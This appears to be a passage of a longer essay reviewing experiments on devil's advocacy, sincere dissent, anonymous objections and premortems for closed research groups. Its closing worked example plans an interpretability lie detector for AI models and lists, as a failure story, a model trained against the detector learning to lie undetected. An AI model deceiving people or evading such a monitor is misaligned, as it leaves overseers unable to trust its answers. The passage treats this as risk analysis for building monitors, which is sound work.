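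Whether conflict helps may also depend on the type of task. Tung and Quaddus cite an experiment by Murrell and colleagues (1993), who found that high-conflict methods such as devil's advocacy helped when a group needed only one member to find the answer. These methods made no difference when the group could do only as well as its weakest member, and they did harm when the result was the sum of everyone's contributions. Checking a proof is a task of the first kind, but choosing a research agenda is less so, because the member who is right may be unable to show it.

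### Where the finding stands

By the end of the 1980s there were enough experiments for meta-analysis, and Schwenk published two. According to Simko, Schwenk concluded in the first that neither method was better than the other at introducing conflict into strategic decisions. The second, from 1990, found that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than individuals who were not, according to De Dreu and Weingart's (2003) review of research on conflict in teams. This finding is about individuals, and a person who reads a critique and then decides alone doesn't have to placate colleagues or a boss who wrote the plan.

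Later experiments with groups mostly favour having a critic. Tung and Quaddus reviewed three studies that compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with consensus in groups using meeting software. In two of them, groups using at least one of the two conflict methods made more valid assumptions than consensus groups. In the third, the assumptions were equally valid but the conflict groups made better recommendations. None of the three studies found a significant difference between the two conflict methods. In their own experiment, with 37 groups of about five people, Tung and Quaddus looked at how members handled conflict and whether they thought it productive. They concluded that both methods were better than consensus, but comparing the two methods with each other gave mixed results.

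The clearest exception is *A Comparison of Three Group Decision-Making Strategies and Their Effects* (Robertson, 2002), which found no significant difference between the two methods and unstructured discussion in decision quality, conflict or commitment. But the experiment had only 12 groups, four for each method, so it could reliably detect only a huge effect, of more than two standard deviations. Its result is therefore compatible with a benefit of the size that others reported. Small samples elsewhere bias the published evidence toward a benefit, because journals are more likely to publish a small experiment that found an effect.

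Fjermestad's overview does not settle whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. Laboratory experiments favour devil's advocacy, while case and field studies support dialectical inquiry. However, the field researchers, like Mason in the original study, did not compare dialectical inquiry with any other method. For a closed group, choosing between the two methods therefore probably matters less than using either one.

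Disagreement that arises on its own among a firm's leaders seems to do less good. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes*, a meta-analysis, found that it damages relationships among top managers and disrupts the way they exchange and combine information. This result does not contradict the experiments, because nobody had appointed these dissenters or given them a procedure. But it shows that conflict among people with careers and budgets at stake can have quite different effects from conflict among students.

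### From a business case to a research agenda

The group experiments typically used a written business case, which Simko estimates a team can exhaust in a few hours at most. The participants were often students, and nobody carried out the plan afterward.

The case contained all the information a group needed. Schweiger and Sandberg acknowledged this, noting that real decision makers have to learn what information they need and where to find it. This limitation is important because Dewatripont and Tirole's prediction was about searching for information. An unpaid advocate who already has the evidence needs only an hour to use it, but the vaccine group's critic might have to spend months reading about related viruses or persuade someone to run an experiment. No one has shown that merely appointing her would make her do that work.

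Students also came to the case without a plan of their own, so the experiments mostly test whether criticism helps people who are still making up their minds. A research group, however, usually reviews an agenda that its leaders have already announced to funders and that its staff joined to pursue. Mason's executives were closer to this position, but his study had no comparison group. Charlan Nemeth and Stefan Schulz-Hardt have studied the separate question of whether it helps if the critic sincerely disagrees.

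The judges' ratings are a further difficulty. A management teacher can recognise a well-argued answer to a case, and a group that has just defended its assumptions against attack will probably write one. But a well-argued plan for a six-year research programme can easily fail. Simko and Chanin preferred business games for this reason, since a game calculates profits regardless of what judges think. Research agendas can't be scored this way, because the calculation relies on market rules written by the game's designers, and research has no equivalent rules.

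Most of the experiments also used each critic only once. A group that appoints a devil's advocate for every decision may learn to sit through the objections and carry on, and the advocate may learn which objections are welcome. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, partly tested repeated use by following middle managers who worked in strategic planning. Fjermestad cites their study among those in which structured conflict improved a team's results. But it too took place in a laboratory, where the managers did not have to keep working for years with the people they had criticised.

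## Experiments comparing assigned with sincere dissent

A critic who believes an objection usually differs from an appointed one in more than sincerity. She has probably thought about the problem for longer, and she knows the evidence that convinced her. An appointee may argue less well. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that people playing devil's advocate can struggle with points they do not believe, which makes their counterarguments superficial. If a group listens to the believer and ignores the appointee, the reason may be that the believer had better arguments.

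An experimenter can test whether sincerity itself matters by having assigned and sincere critics deliver the same script, changing only what listeners know about the critic. Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues did this in two studies published in 2001. In Che and Kartik's model, a critic who disagrees searches harder for evidence, but a script removes that advantage because neither critic does any searching. Nemeth's studies therefore measure how people react to each kind of critic, not how well each would prepare.

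Stefan Schulz-Hardt and his colleagues instead asked people for their opinions and then formed groups whose members agreed or disagreed. Participants argued in their own words, which is more realistic, but the arguments therefore varied from group to group.

### The same script from two kinds of critic

Nemeth described both of her studies in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, four people sat at a table, separated by partitions, and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing from eight ranges, the lowest "$1 to $75,000" and the highest "over $525,000". Nemeth knew from a pretest that people would favour a low award, and every participant started below $150,000.

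Each participant then read the votes and arguments of the other three, which the researchers had written in advance. Two of the others always agreed with her. The third also agreed in the condition without dissent, but argued for high compensation in the other two conditions. Some participants believed that this was the person's real opinion, while others knew that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both cases.

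Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted them, separated original thoughts from paraphrases, and recorded whether they favoured the participant's own position or considered both sides. People who had faced the sincere dissenter generally had the most original thoughts, and they gave balanced attention to the two sides. Compared with them, people who had faced the devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting their initial position. Nemeth and her colleagues call this *bolstering*, because people build up the case for the view they already hold when they should be reconsidering it. A staged debate could therefore leave the leaders of a research group surer of their agenda and convinced that they had examined the alternative.

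Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether an advocate does better when listeners know that she means what she says. Groups of four discussed a management problem by computer for eight rounds. The critic in each group worked for the researchers and typed from a script. Participants either took her for a sincere dissenter or knew that the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. Among those who faced an advocate, some did not know her own opinion, some knew that she privately agreed with the majority, and some knew that she believed what she was arguing.

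Participants then proposed as many solutions to the problem as they could. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter proposed more solutions and scored highest on a measure of creativity that combined number and quality. What participants knew about an advocate's own opinion made no significant difference. The benefit disappeared even with the advocate who openly believed her case and typed the same words as the sincere dissenter, when the only difference was that someone had asked her to.

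Nemeth thinks that a role-player does not show the courage of a real dissenter. She suggests that listeners also treat the role-player differently, because they cannot hope to change the mind of someone who is playing a part. She came to this explanation after seeing the results, and neither study tested it separately.

The studies do not show that sincere dissent leads to better decisions, either. An award for pain and suffering has no correct answer, and a long list of solutions helps only if the group then picks a good one. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) added in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* that people may react differently to a different opinion when they read it alone than when they argue about it in a group.

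### Groups whose members really disagreed

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations, in groups of three. In some groups all three members had favoured the same option beforehand, and in others one disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. The researchers looked at what information each group chose to seek. Groups that lean towards an option tend to look for information that supports it, which makes them less likely to find out if they are wrong.

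Real disagreement prevented this one-sidedness better than a devil's advocate did. Confidence was an important reason, presumably because people who all agree feel sure of their choice and see little need for contrary evidence. A like-minded research group could make the same mistake by running only experiments likely to support its plan.

This result is good support for Nemeth's ranking, because different researchers obtained it from working adults in real discussions. But 201 people make only 67 groups of three, or about 17 for each of the four combinations if the researchers divided them evenly. The devil's advocate may also still have done some good, since a less effective remedy can be better than none.

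Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, used the same four combinations to study escalation, people's tendency to persist with a losing course of action or put more into it. Participants first said individually how they would divide money between two alternatives. The researchers then formed groups of three whose members agreed or disagreed, and the groups made a series of decisions. Escalation fell in groups that both disagreed and had a devil's advocate.

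The benefit appeared where a group had both an appointed critic and a sincere one, which does not fit the idea that an appointed critic is just a weaker version of a sincere one. Perhaps the role gave people with real doubts a chance to press them. Less escalation is not always better, though, and Greitemeyer and colleagues themselves discussed whether the groups had behaved rationally. A research group that dropped every programme after two disappointing years would abandon some that would have succeeded.

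The 2006 experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues is more informative about the quality of decisions, because its problem had a correct answer. Students in 135 groups of three acted as an airline's selection committee and chose one of four candidates for a pilot's job. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad.

In most groups, the researchers divided this information so that members could recognise the best candidate only by combining what each of them knew. Psychologists call this arrangement a *hidden profile*. Each student knew all four good points of each weaker candidate but only two of its six bad ones. For the best candidate, each student knew three of its good points and all three bad ones.

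| Group | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All members favoured the same weaker candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and none favoured the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one favoured the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Every member had all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped even when everyone was wrong at the start. Groups whose members disagreed talked for an average of 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the information, while like-minded groups talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. In one like-minded group, members told each other whom they preferred, found that they agreed, and chose that candidate without mentioning any of the information.

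However, the evidence that disagreement helps when everyone in the group is wrong is fragile. If one more of the 28 like-minded groups had chosen the best candidate, the difference would not have been statistically significant. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues acknowledged that earlier experiments also gave little support. Stasser and Titus, whose 1985 experiment started this line of research, found no benefit from conflicting opinions, possibly because few of their groups disagreed as intended. In a 2002 experiment by Brodbeck and colleagues, groups with a single dissenter found the right answer only 5% of the time, and like-minded groups never did.

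Having one member who favours the right answer has a much larger benefit, and the statistical evidence for it is stronger. But the researchers could not randomly assign who favoured the best candidate, and people who saw that candidate's merits early may also have been better at the task. The experimenters also told the groups that one candidate was clearly the best and that each member held some unique information, an advantage that a research group lacks.

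### Compared with what?

The experiments support the statement in *Minority Dissent and Social Acceptance in Collaborative Learning Groups* that natural dissent is more effective than contrived dissent. Schlitz presented the interview with Nemeth as an explanation of why playing devil's advocate doesn't work, but the experiments don't support that stronger conclusion.

That ranking is useful to a group that can choose between assigned and sincere dissent. A group with no critic needs to know whether appointing one is better than nothing, and most of the evidence, including the hidden-profile experiment by Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, suggests that it is. The 2006 experiment did not include a devil's advocate, so it cannot contradict this. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues accepted from earlier reviews that devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry improve group decisions, and suspected that part of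 the benefit may come from the structure these methods give to a discussion. If so, a group could gain from the procedure even if nobody found the critic convincing.

The claim that devil's advocates backfire also depends on the comparison. Nemeth reports that people who faced an advocate defended their own view more than people who faced a sincere dissenter. The advocate may have made people more defensive, or the sincere dissenter may only have made them less so. Comparing the advocate condition with the condition without dissent would help show which explanation is right, but Nemeth's account does not include that result.

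Her account also omits the number of participants and the size of the differences. This matters most for her comparison of the three kinds of advocate, because a small experiment could easily miss a moderate advantage for the advocate who believed what she argued. *Conviction by Proxy*, an essay by the developer of a method for collecting anonymous objections, calls bolstering one of Nemeth's most replicated results. But the main results of her second study were about solutions, and Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey measured the information groups sought. These experiments agree that sincere dissent is better, but they did not repeatedly measure bolstering.

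### When nobody in the group disagrees

A closed group may have no sincere dissenters. People who doubt its agenda may never have applied for a job there, and if Wing Suen is right about how people judge expertise, the leaders would probably have thought them badly informed. When Schlitz asked how a group can make good decisions if everyone agrees, Nemeth only restated the advantage of sincere dissent, which doesn't help a group that has no dissenter.

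Schulz-Hardt and colleagues recommended forming committees from people who disagree, but pointed out that an organisation can do this only if it knows people's opinions in advance and can choose new members for a particular decision. A managerial board that makes many decisions over several years cannot keep changing its members, and neither can most research groups. The researchers concluded that such groups need substitutes for sincere dissent, and left finding them to future work.

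Schulz-Hardt and colleagues did suggest two practices. Leaders can invite contributions instead of steering the discussion, and groups can adopt a norm that members should criticise each other's ideas. Other researchers had linked both practices to better decisions on this kind of problem. However, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues thought the practices might work partly by encouraging people to express disagreement they already felt, in which case they would help less in a group that really was unanimous.

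Some groups appear unanimous only because members keep their doubts to themselves. Before appointing a devil's advocate, a director could therefore ask each member for a private written opinion of the agenda, much as the experimenters recorded everyone's preference before the discussions began. If someone objects, the group has a sincere dissenter and should hear from that person. If nobody objects, the group would realistically have no critic unless the director appointed one, which makes the case for appointing one much stronger.

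### Appointed critics who believe the objection

Suppose a virologist in the vaccine group thinks the virus can alter the protein, and the director asks her to be devil's advocate at the annual review. If the second study by Nemeth and colleagues is a good guide, this is a mistake, because her colleagues may treat her objection as part of the exercise even though they know she believes it. The director would do better to ask for her opinion without assigning her a role.

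Assigning a critic the role of devil's advocate is supposed to protect her, since colleagues should not resent objections that she had to make. But devil's advocates who keep opposing others can also end up disliked or isolated, according to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues warned that sincere dissent tends to prolong discussion and make groups less cohesive.

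The evidence against appointing a critic who believes the objections comes from one condition of one experiment, in which the critic could only type scripted comments. The virologist's colleagues would have known her views for years, could question her, and would notice if she kept objecting after the review. This might convince them that she was not just playing a part. The same may be true of a standing red team whose members believe their objections.

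The Catholic Church, which created the office of devil's advocate, later tried a sincere critic. In 1587 it began to require a devil's advocate to argue against every candidate for sainthood. The advocate might argue that all of a candidate's miracles were fraudulent. The Church eliminated the traditional position in 1983. When it considered Mother Teresa, it invited Christopher Hitchens, a writer who had already called her a fraud, to argue against her. It heard him but decided that his argument was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that he still caused the Church to examine the evidence more carefully, but she gives no evidence for this.

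A closed group could similarly invite a known opponent of its agenda to speak under a nondisclosure agreement. The group would be choosing its critic, but his earlier public criticism would show that he had not adopted his view for the occasion.

### Anonymous objections

Anonymity might let a sincere dissenter speak without risking her career. *The Eyes Have It* (McLeod, Baron and colleagues, 1997) compared groups that discussed an investment decision face to face, by computer under their own names, and by computer anonymously. People with a minority view argued for it most often when they were anonymous, but they had the most influence face to face.

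According to Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, the person in the minority in this experiment had all the relevant information. The conditions that made it easiest to speak therefore also made it easier for the group to ignore a better-informed member. Anonymity may not fully explain this, since dissenters who used their own names on a computer also had less influence than those who spoke in person.

*Identification of Comment Authorship in Anonymous Group Support Systems* (Hayne, Pollard and Rice, 2003) cites a meta-analysis by Postmes and Lea of nine experiments with 264 groups. Anonymity increased the number of remarks, especially critical ones, but had no significant effect on the quality of decisions.

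Colleagues may also work out who wrote an objection. Hayne and colleagues asked the members of 32 small groups to guess who wrote comments from an anonymous brainstorming session. Most guesses were wrong, but they were more accurate than chance, and members guessed better when they had heard more from the others beforehand. In a small research group with a long history, an anonymous memo about the protein might not stay anonymous for long. If colleagues guess wrong, they may hold the objection against someone who never made it.

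Another weakness, according to *Conviction by Proxy*, is that an anonymous objector cannot answer the first rebuttal. The essay suggests that the whole group adopt the doubt as its own question, or that the objector come forward. It also assumes that an anonymous objection will not provoke bolstering, because somebody really holds it, but offers no experiment to support this.

A group could also let the author reply under a pseudonym throughout the discussion. This might preserve some of the effect of sincere dissent, because Nemeth's participants also saw the sincere dissenter's words only as text on a screen. But they believed that the text came from a particular member of their group, and a pseudonym might not be as convincing.

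## Premortems: the procedure, the experiments and their use on research projects

A premortem lets people voice doubts openly without standing out as critics, because everyone in the room is asked to imagine that the project has failed and explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein, who devised the exercise, argued in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) that projects often fail because people with reservations are reluctant to voice them during planning. Patty McDermott of MITRE, a US research organisation, says that a team can do a premortem in under half an hour. A closed group therefore has little to lose by trying one, unless it comes away thinking that it has tested its plan more thoroughly than it has.

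### Klein's procedure and why it should work

Klein's article and his 2003 book *The Power of Intuition*, which the handout *The Pre‐Mortem* summarises, together give six steps:

1. The team learns the plan well enough to criticise it.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. In the book's version, the leader looks into a crystal ball and sees a disaster so embarrassing that the team members no longer speak to each other. The ball isn't good enough to show the cause.
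3. For about three minutes, each person writes down reasons for the failure, especially ones that would normally be impolitic to mention.
4. The project manager reads out one reason. The others take turns adding one that is not yet on the list, until nobody has any left.
5. The team deals with the two or three most worrying reasons and schedules another meeting for the rest.
6. Every three or four months, the team rereads the list and looks for signs that any of the problems are emerging.

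Klein's best example is a project to give military air-campaign planners new algorithms. In the premortem, a team member who had been silent during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut, which they had been reluctant to mention. The team adopted it, and Klein reports that the project was highly successful. Team members already knew about both the flaw and the remedy, so the premortem worked by drawing out what they knew, as Schweiger and Sandberg's results suggest structured conflict does.

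Klein has two explanations for why this should work better than asking what might go wrong. One is that people accept the failure as a fact, so they only have to explain it. He thinks that people who worry about a plan still unconsciously assume it will work, which limits what they can imagine.

The other is permission to voice doubts. In a 2022 class that McDermott attended, Klein gave the audience time to read the agenda and then asked for comments. Nobody spoke. When he asked who had silently questioned the agenda, people quickly raised their hands, including McDermott. She had noticed some oddities but assumed he had a reason for them. A premortem gives people a motive to speak, because finding a flaw is a way to look clever.

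*Joy Leads to Overconfidence, and a Simple Countermeasure* offers much the same two explanations, that the exercise frees people's imaginations and makes doubts legitimate, but reports finding no empirical evidence for the strategy. If the exercise works through certainty, someone working alone should benefit about as much as a team, whereas if it works by giving permission, the benefit should be greatest where people are most afraid to speak. Many of the experiments mainly test certainty, because they gave students somebody else's plan and nobody risked offending a boss.

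A closed group with nervous junior staff might gain more than those experiments suggest. It might also gain less, because people have to read their reasons aloud, and a researcher afraid of the director can write "we ran out of money" instead of what she really thinks. It is also unclear how leaders react to doubts they have asked for. A director can't dismiss one colleague as a role-player when everyone has the same role, but could dismiss the whole list as the product of an exercise, much as Nemeth's participants seem to have discounted the devil's advocate.

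### Where the 30% comes from

In 1989, Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Recommendations of the premortem often rely on this figure. Klein wrote that the research had found that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%," but Collins points out in *The premortem*, a review of the evidence, that the research did not measure this. Mitchell and her colleagues did not assess the quality of the reasons, so the word "correctly" has no support.

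The finding suggests that a team that would normally think of ten reasons for a failure would think of about thirteen in a premortem. The extra three might include the one that matters, or they might all be trivial. To find out which reasons were correct, a researcher would need a project that had actually failed and a reliable account of why.

Klein's version has nevertheless spread. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) repeats it almost word for word. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, about a health clinic's programme to help smokers quit, goes further and credits prospective hindsight with a 30% gain in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes. This would make it a forecasting method, a use nobody had tested. The original researchers were more careful and theorised that looking back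 on a future event "might improve decision making", according to FM Magazine's *The premortem* (2012).

### Lower confidence

Experimenters have measured confidence more often than any other outcome, and their results on it agree. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 influenza outbreak. The five conditions included a premortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons alone. According to Collins, the premortem lowered confidence about twice as much as either list did. The students then thought of solutions, and afterwards confidence rose most among those who had done the premortem.

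That recovery matters for a research group because a team that lists ten ways to fail and writes a remedy beside each may finish the meeting about as sure of its plan as it was at the start. This is reasonable if the remedies would work, but a confidence rating doesn't measure whether they would.

*Premortem*, a 2020 poster by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, reported two smaller experiments. Students considered a university IT department's plan to have them change their email passwords within five days because of a possible security breach. In the first experiment, 53 students either imagined that the plan had completely failed (the premortem), imagined that it had completely succeeded, or did an unrelated task. Confidence fell most after the premortem, by a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, and only the premortem group differed from the control group. In the second, 43 students did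 a premortem either alone or in a group. Confidence did not differ significantly between the two, which fits the idea that treating failure as certain matters more than having permission to criticise. But with so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, and students have little to fear from criticising a password policy.

The poster's title mentions group brainstorming, but neither experiment compared a premortem with ordinary brainstorming. Keysor and colleagues inferred that the procedure had improved idea generation, but they reported results only on how confident people were and how well they thought they understood the plan. They left the reasons, solutions and forecasts for later studies.

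*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022) reports the largest experiments, three preregistered studies and a pilot with 2,345 people in total. Participants predicted the results of basketball playoffs (937 people) or fantasy football (708), set themselves health goals (615), or said how many anagrams they would solve (85). They then gave reasons for an imagined bad result, an imagined good one, or, in some studies, a result that could have been either. Some studies also had a group that imagined nothing. The premortem reduced overconfidence, especially compared with imagining success. That comparison probably overstates the premortem's effect, because imagining success may itself make people more confident.

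None of this shows whether confidence falls further for bad plans than for good ones. An experimenter could test this with plans whose outcomes are already known. If confidence fell equally for both, a research group could get the same benefit by subtracting a fixed amount from its estimate of success.

### The number and quality of the reasons

Two experiments at Michigan Technological University compared the premortem with asking people for a worst-case scenario, and they provide some of the clearest evidence on how many reasons a plan might fail each method produces. In one, 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, and the two methods produced similar numbers of reasons and solutions. In the other, 82 people evaluated a complex plan that was unfamiliar to them, and the premortem produced more reasons. A research group reviewing its own agenda is more like the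 people in the first experiment. In both experiments, the methods prompted different kinds of reasons, so a group might learn something by using both methods.

The best evidence on quality is Gallop and Bischoff's (2016) comparison of premortems with brainstorming, which is also the subject of the dissertation *How to Catch a Black Swan*. As Collins describes it, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers were trained in one of the two techniques and worked in teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that previously used only a contact fuse, and to recommend changes. A panel of senior faculty scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. A risk counted as "quality" only if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility.

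The premortem teams found significantly more quality risks and proposed more effective changes. The scenario came from a historical case, so the panel could also check the teams' lists against serious risks that the people in that case had missed, and the premortem teams identified more of those too. This comes much closer to testing correctness than anything Mitchell and her colleagues did. However, the sample was small, since 101 people make at most 25 teams, and the researchers used a case in which they knew something had been overlooked. A technique that makes people list more disasters will do well on such a case, but might do badly on a basically sound plan.

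Gandhi and her colleagues also report in *Problems with Premortems* that people who imagined failing tended to blame things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, rather than their own skill or effort. This may be accurate for a basketball prediction, but in a research group the same tendency could fill the list with reasons nobody can do anything about and leave the mistakes in the plan unmentioned.

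Some of Klein's examples are of this kind. An executive at one very large company said that an environmental project had failed because interest waned when the chief executive retired, and another blamed a government agency's change of policy. Such reasons are also safer to read aloud, because the reader isn't blaming anyone in the room. A leader could counter this by asking everyone to include at least one reason that was the team's own fault, though Gandhi and her colleagues did not test this.

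### Whether projects go better

Very few premortem studies have followed a plan through to its execution. The main exception is *Premortem light* (2016), an experiment with 48 members of a university's officer-training corps. Small teams completed six unfamiliar field challenges, using a short premortem for three and their usual way of checking a plan for the other three. With the premortem, they made better plans, were less likely to fixate on one approach, and made significantly fewer errors, and the whole course took no longer.

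This is encouraging, because errors in carrying out a plan do not depend on how anyone feels about the plan. Each team also served as its own comparison, so differences in ability between teams matter less. But a field challenge ends quickly, and it is clear afterward what went wrong. Someone who spots a problem can also fix it immediately, which a research group often can't do.

Gandhi and her colleagues found that people who had done a premortem were no more likely than others to take a chance to improve their results, for example by doing research or revising a prediction. The participants worked individually and online, so the result may not apply to a team whose manager follows up on the list. It does suggest that most of a premortem's value, if it has any, depends on what happens after the meeting.

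There are also field data from a closed setting, the Savannah River Site, a US nuclear facility. *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, from EFCOG, an association of contractors at Department of Energy facilities, describes 39 premortems held there over almost eight years. The sessions took about three hours each and identified 1,232 risks in total, with an average of 32 per session and a range of 11 to 60. Projects later reviewed their activities one by one to look for further risks. Of the 425 risks that reached the projects' risk registers, 313 (74%) came from premortems and the rest from the later reviews.

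The 74% does not support EFCOG's conclusion that premortems find risks far more efficiently than other techniques, because the premortems came first and could pick up all the obvious risks. If the order had been reversed, the activity reviews might have found most of them. The figure also leaves out any risk that both methods missed, and EFCOG did not compare the registers with what eventually went wrong. A team that stopped after the premortem would have missed 112 risks that it later thought worth recording. These were not just minor risks, since the proportions of major, moderate and low risks were similar for both methods.

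### Misuse, and premortems without a record

Klein thinks people often misuse the exercise. In 2019 he wrote *Rendering a Powerful Tool Flaccid*, a paper on its misuse on Wall Street, with Paul Sonkin and Paul Johnson, two former investors who had also taught finance. The three discussed premortems and when they fall short in the Capital Allocators episode *Conducting Pre-Mortem Analysis*.

His instructions suggest what would spoil a premortem. A leader who asks what *might* go wrong drops the assumption that failure is certain and ends up running an ordinary critique session. If people talk before they write, the most vocal members will set the direction, so EFCOG forbids talking during the writing period, which lasts up to 20 minutes. Vague answers are also a problem, and McDermott tells participants to go beyond "budget, time, or management".

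Timing is harder to get right. John Huston, who manages a group of start-up investors in Ohio, told FM Magazine that he holds the premortem about three-quarters of the way through investigating a company, when his team knows the company well but has not yet invested. EFCOG prefers to hold it earlier, because criticism causes less guilt before people have committed themselves. A research group that holds its first premortem after announcing its agenda to funders can probably change only details.

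The most serious misuse may be to treat the exercise as a test that the plan has passed. Klein complains that other forms of problem analysis often subtly discourage people from finding a showstopper. But in his procedure the manager uses the list to strengthen the plan, which assumes that the plan will go ahead. Susan Lesser, a consultant who has run many premortems, told FM Magazine that the facilitator must understand that a worthwhile project has to go forward. That advice is sensible for a product launch but much less suitable for a research agenda, where the main question is whether the project is worthwhile.

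A premortem can also lead to the opposite mistake, too much caution. Mark Beasley, a professor of risk management, told the magazine that premortems could make organisations forget that growth requires risk. In ShadowBox Training's online course *The Power of Pre-mortems*, Klein now teaches variations that may help, one for ranking the possible failures and another for weighing the risks of a plan against those of doing nothing.

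Closed groups have an additional problem because the list of failures is sensitive. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), in *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, recommended the exercise for US national security planning. Miller led an external red team that reviewed military concepts and strategies from 2002 to 2007, and the team learned something new from every premortem in about two dozen reviews. But he and Rosenblum warned that opponents inside the government could use the results against a plan, that even the existence of a premortem could leak to the press or Congress, and that participants could use the exercise to weaken the plan. They therefore held premortems quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record.

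This probably makes people more candid, but it removes Klein's last step, because the group has no list to reread. If the project failed two years later, the group could not check whether someone had predicted the failure, and it would never learn whose warnings to take seriously. The trusted group is also likely to be like-minded. A less drastic solution would be to keep one copy of the list under the same restrictions as the plan.

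### Early tests at X, and Murphyjitsu

X is a laboratory for ambitious technology that belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. According to Moonshots' *Astro Teller's AMA* (2023), a podcast episode, Astro Teller, the head of X, held a premortem before the first public launch of a project called Wing. The team imagined that the launch had been a "gut-wrenching failure", wrote down why, and then spent two months fixing those problems. Nobody can say how the launch would have gone without the delay.

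X has a more useful practice for research agendas. In *The Moonshot Factory Operating Manual*, Teller (2016) described *kill signals*, measures that a team agrees on at the start and uses to decide when to walk away. One team, Foghorn, made carbon-neutral fuel from seawater. The chemistry worked, but the team could not see how to make the fuel as cheap as petrol within five to ten years. Its members started to make excuses, such as saying that a breakthrough could be close. But they had already agreed on the kill signals, and they shelved the project.

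Teller also makes each team's biggest risks its milestones, so a team earns more money by overcoming a major risk, not by progressing on the easy parts. All this is easier at X than in most closed groups, because X expects to drop about half of the projects that reach its year-long incubation stage and can move the staff to other work. If a small institute dropped its only agenda, its staff would lose their jobs.

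The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, developed a version of the premortem called *Murphyjitsu*. The planner writes down concrete next steps and deadlines, then imagines a message from the future saying that the plan failed. If the message would not come as a complete shock, the planner works out the most plausible cause of failure, adds one action to prevent it, and imagines the message again. The plan is ready when the message would be a complete shock.

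The makers of Murphyjitsu illustrate the need for it with a study in which 37 psychology students estimated how long their theses would take if everything went as badly as possible. The average estimate was 48.6 days, and the actual average was 55.5. They cite many anecdotes for the technique as a whole but no formal research. They also warn that people's sense of surprise is reliable only where they have relevant experience. A driver who skids on ice for the first time will confidently brake, which is wrong. Researchers with a really new agenda are in a similar position, so if failure would shock them, that is weak evidence that the agenda is sound.

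### A worked example

Suppose six researchers at a closed AI company plan a two-year project in interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. They want to build a detector that monitors a model's internal activity and flags lies, meaning answers that conflict with information the model has. They will develop the detector on lies they instruct the model to tell, then use it to monitor the company's products.

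Before a team starts work on a detector, its manager asks the team to imagine that two years have passed and the company has abandoned the project. After a few minutes of writing, the team has five possible explanations for why.

| Why the project failed | Could the team have prevented it? | Early check |
|---|---|---|
| The detector recognised models that were following an instruction to lie, but missed lies that nobody had requested | Perhaps, with different training data | Try it on unrequested lies |
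| It raised so many false alarms that product staff switched it off | Partly | Estimate how rare lies are |
| The next model worked differently inside, and the detector no longer worked | Partly | Build it on an old model and try it on the successor |
| Other staff trained the model to avoid alarms, and it learned to lie undetected | Yes, by restricting who could use the detector in training | Run a small version of that training |
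| The company moved half the team to a product launch | No | None |

The second story can be checked with arithmetic alone. Suppose the model gives a million answers a day, of which 100 are lies, and the detector catches 90% of lies but also flags 1% of honest answers. It will raise 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one in a hundred will be real. Before writing any code, the team can learn from this that it needs a far lower rate of false alarms, or a quick second check on every alarm.

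The first story could end the project, because a detector that catches only requested lies is useless as a monitor. It also takes little work to investigate, so the team makes it the kill signal. A colleague outside the team trains a small model to give false answers on certain subjects by rewarding it for them, without instructing it to lie. He does not tell the team which subjects he chose. The project stops after ten weeks unless the detector catches at least half of these lies while flagging no more than 1% of honest answers. It also stops if the detector does no better than a second model that simply reads the answers, because the company could use that model instead.

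The team writes down these thresholds before the test, while nobody has a result to defend. The vaccine group had no thresholds, so its members and their reviewer could interpret the same lack of results in opposite ways. Agreeing on a threshold settles in advance what will count as bad news, though it does not guarantee that either side is right about the science.

The test will sometimes be wrong. Suppose 40% of projects like this could succeed, and that 90% of those would pass the test, along with 30% of the hopeless ones. Out of 1,000 projects, 460 would fail the test, and only 40 of these could have succeeded. A failed test therefore lowers the chance of success from 40% to about 9%, and stopping saves 94 of the 104 weeks. But the company also loses one in ten of the projects that would have worked. Whether stopping is worthwhile depends on how valuable a working detector would be and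 on what else the six researchers could do.

### Failures a like-minded team would miss

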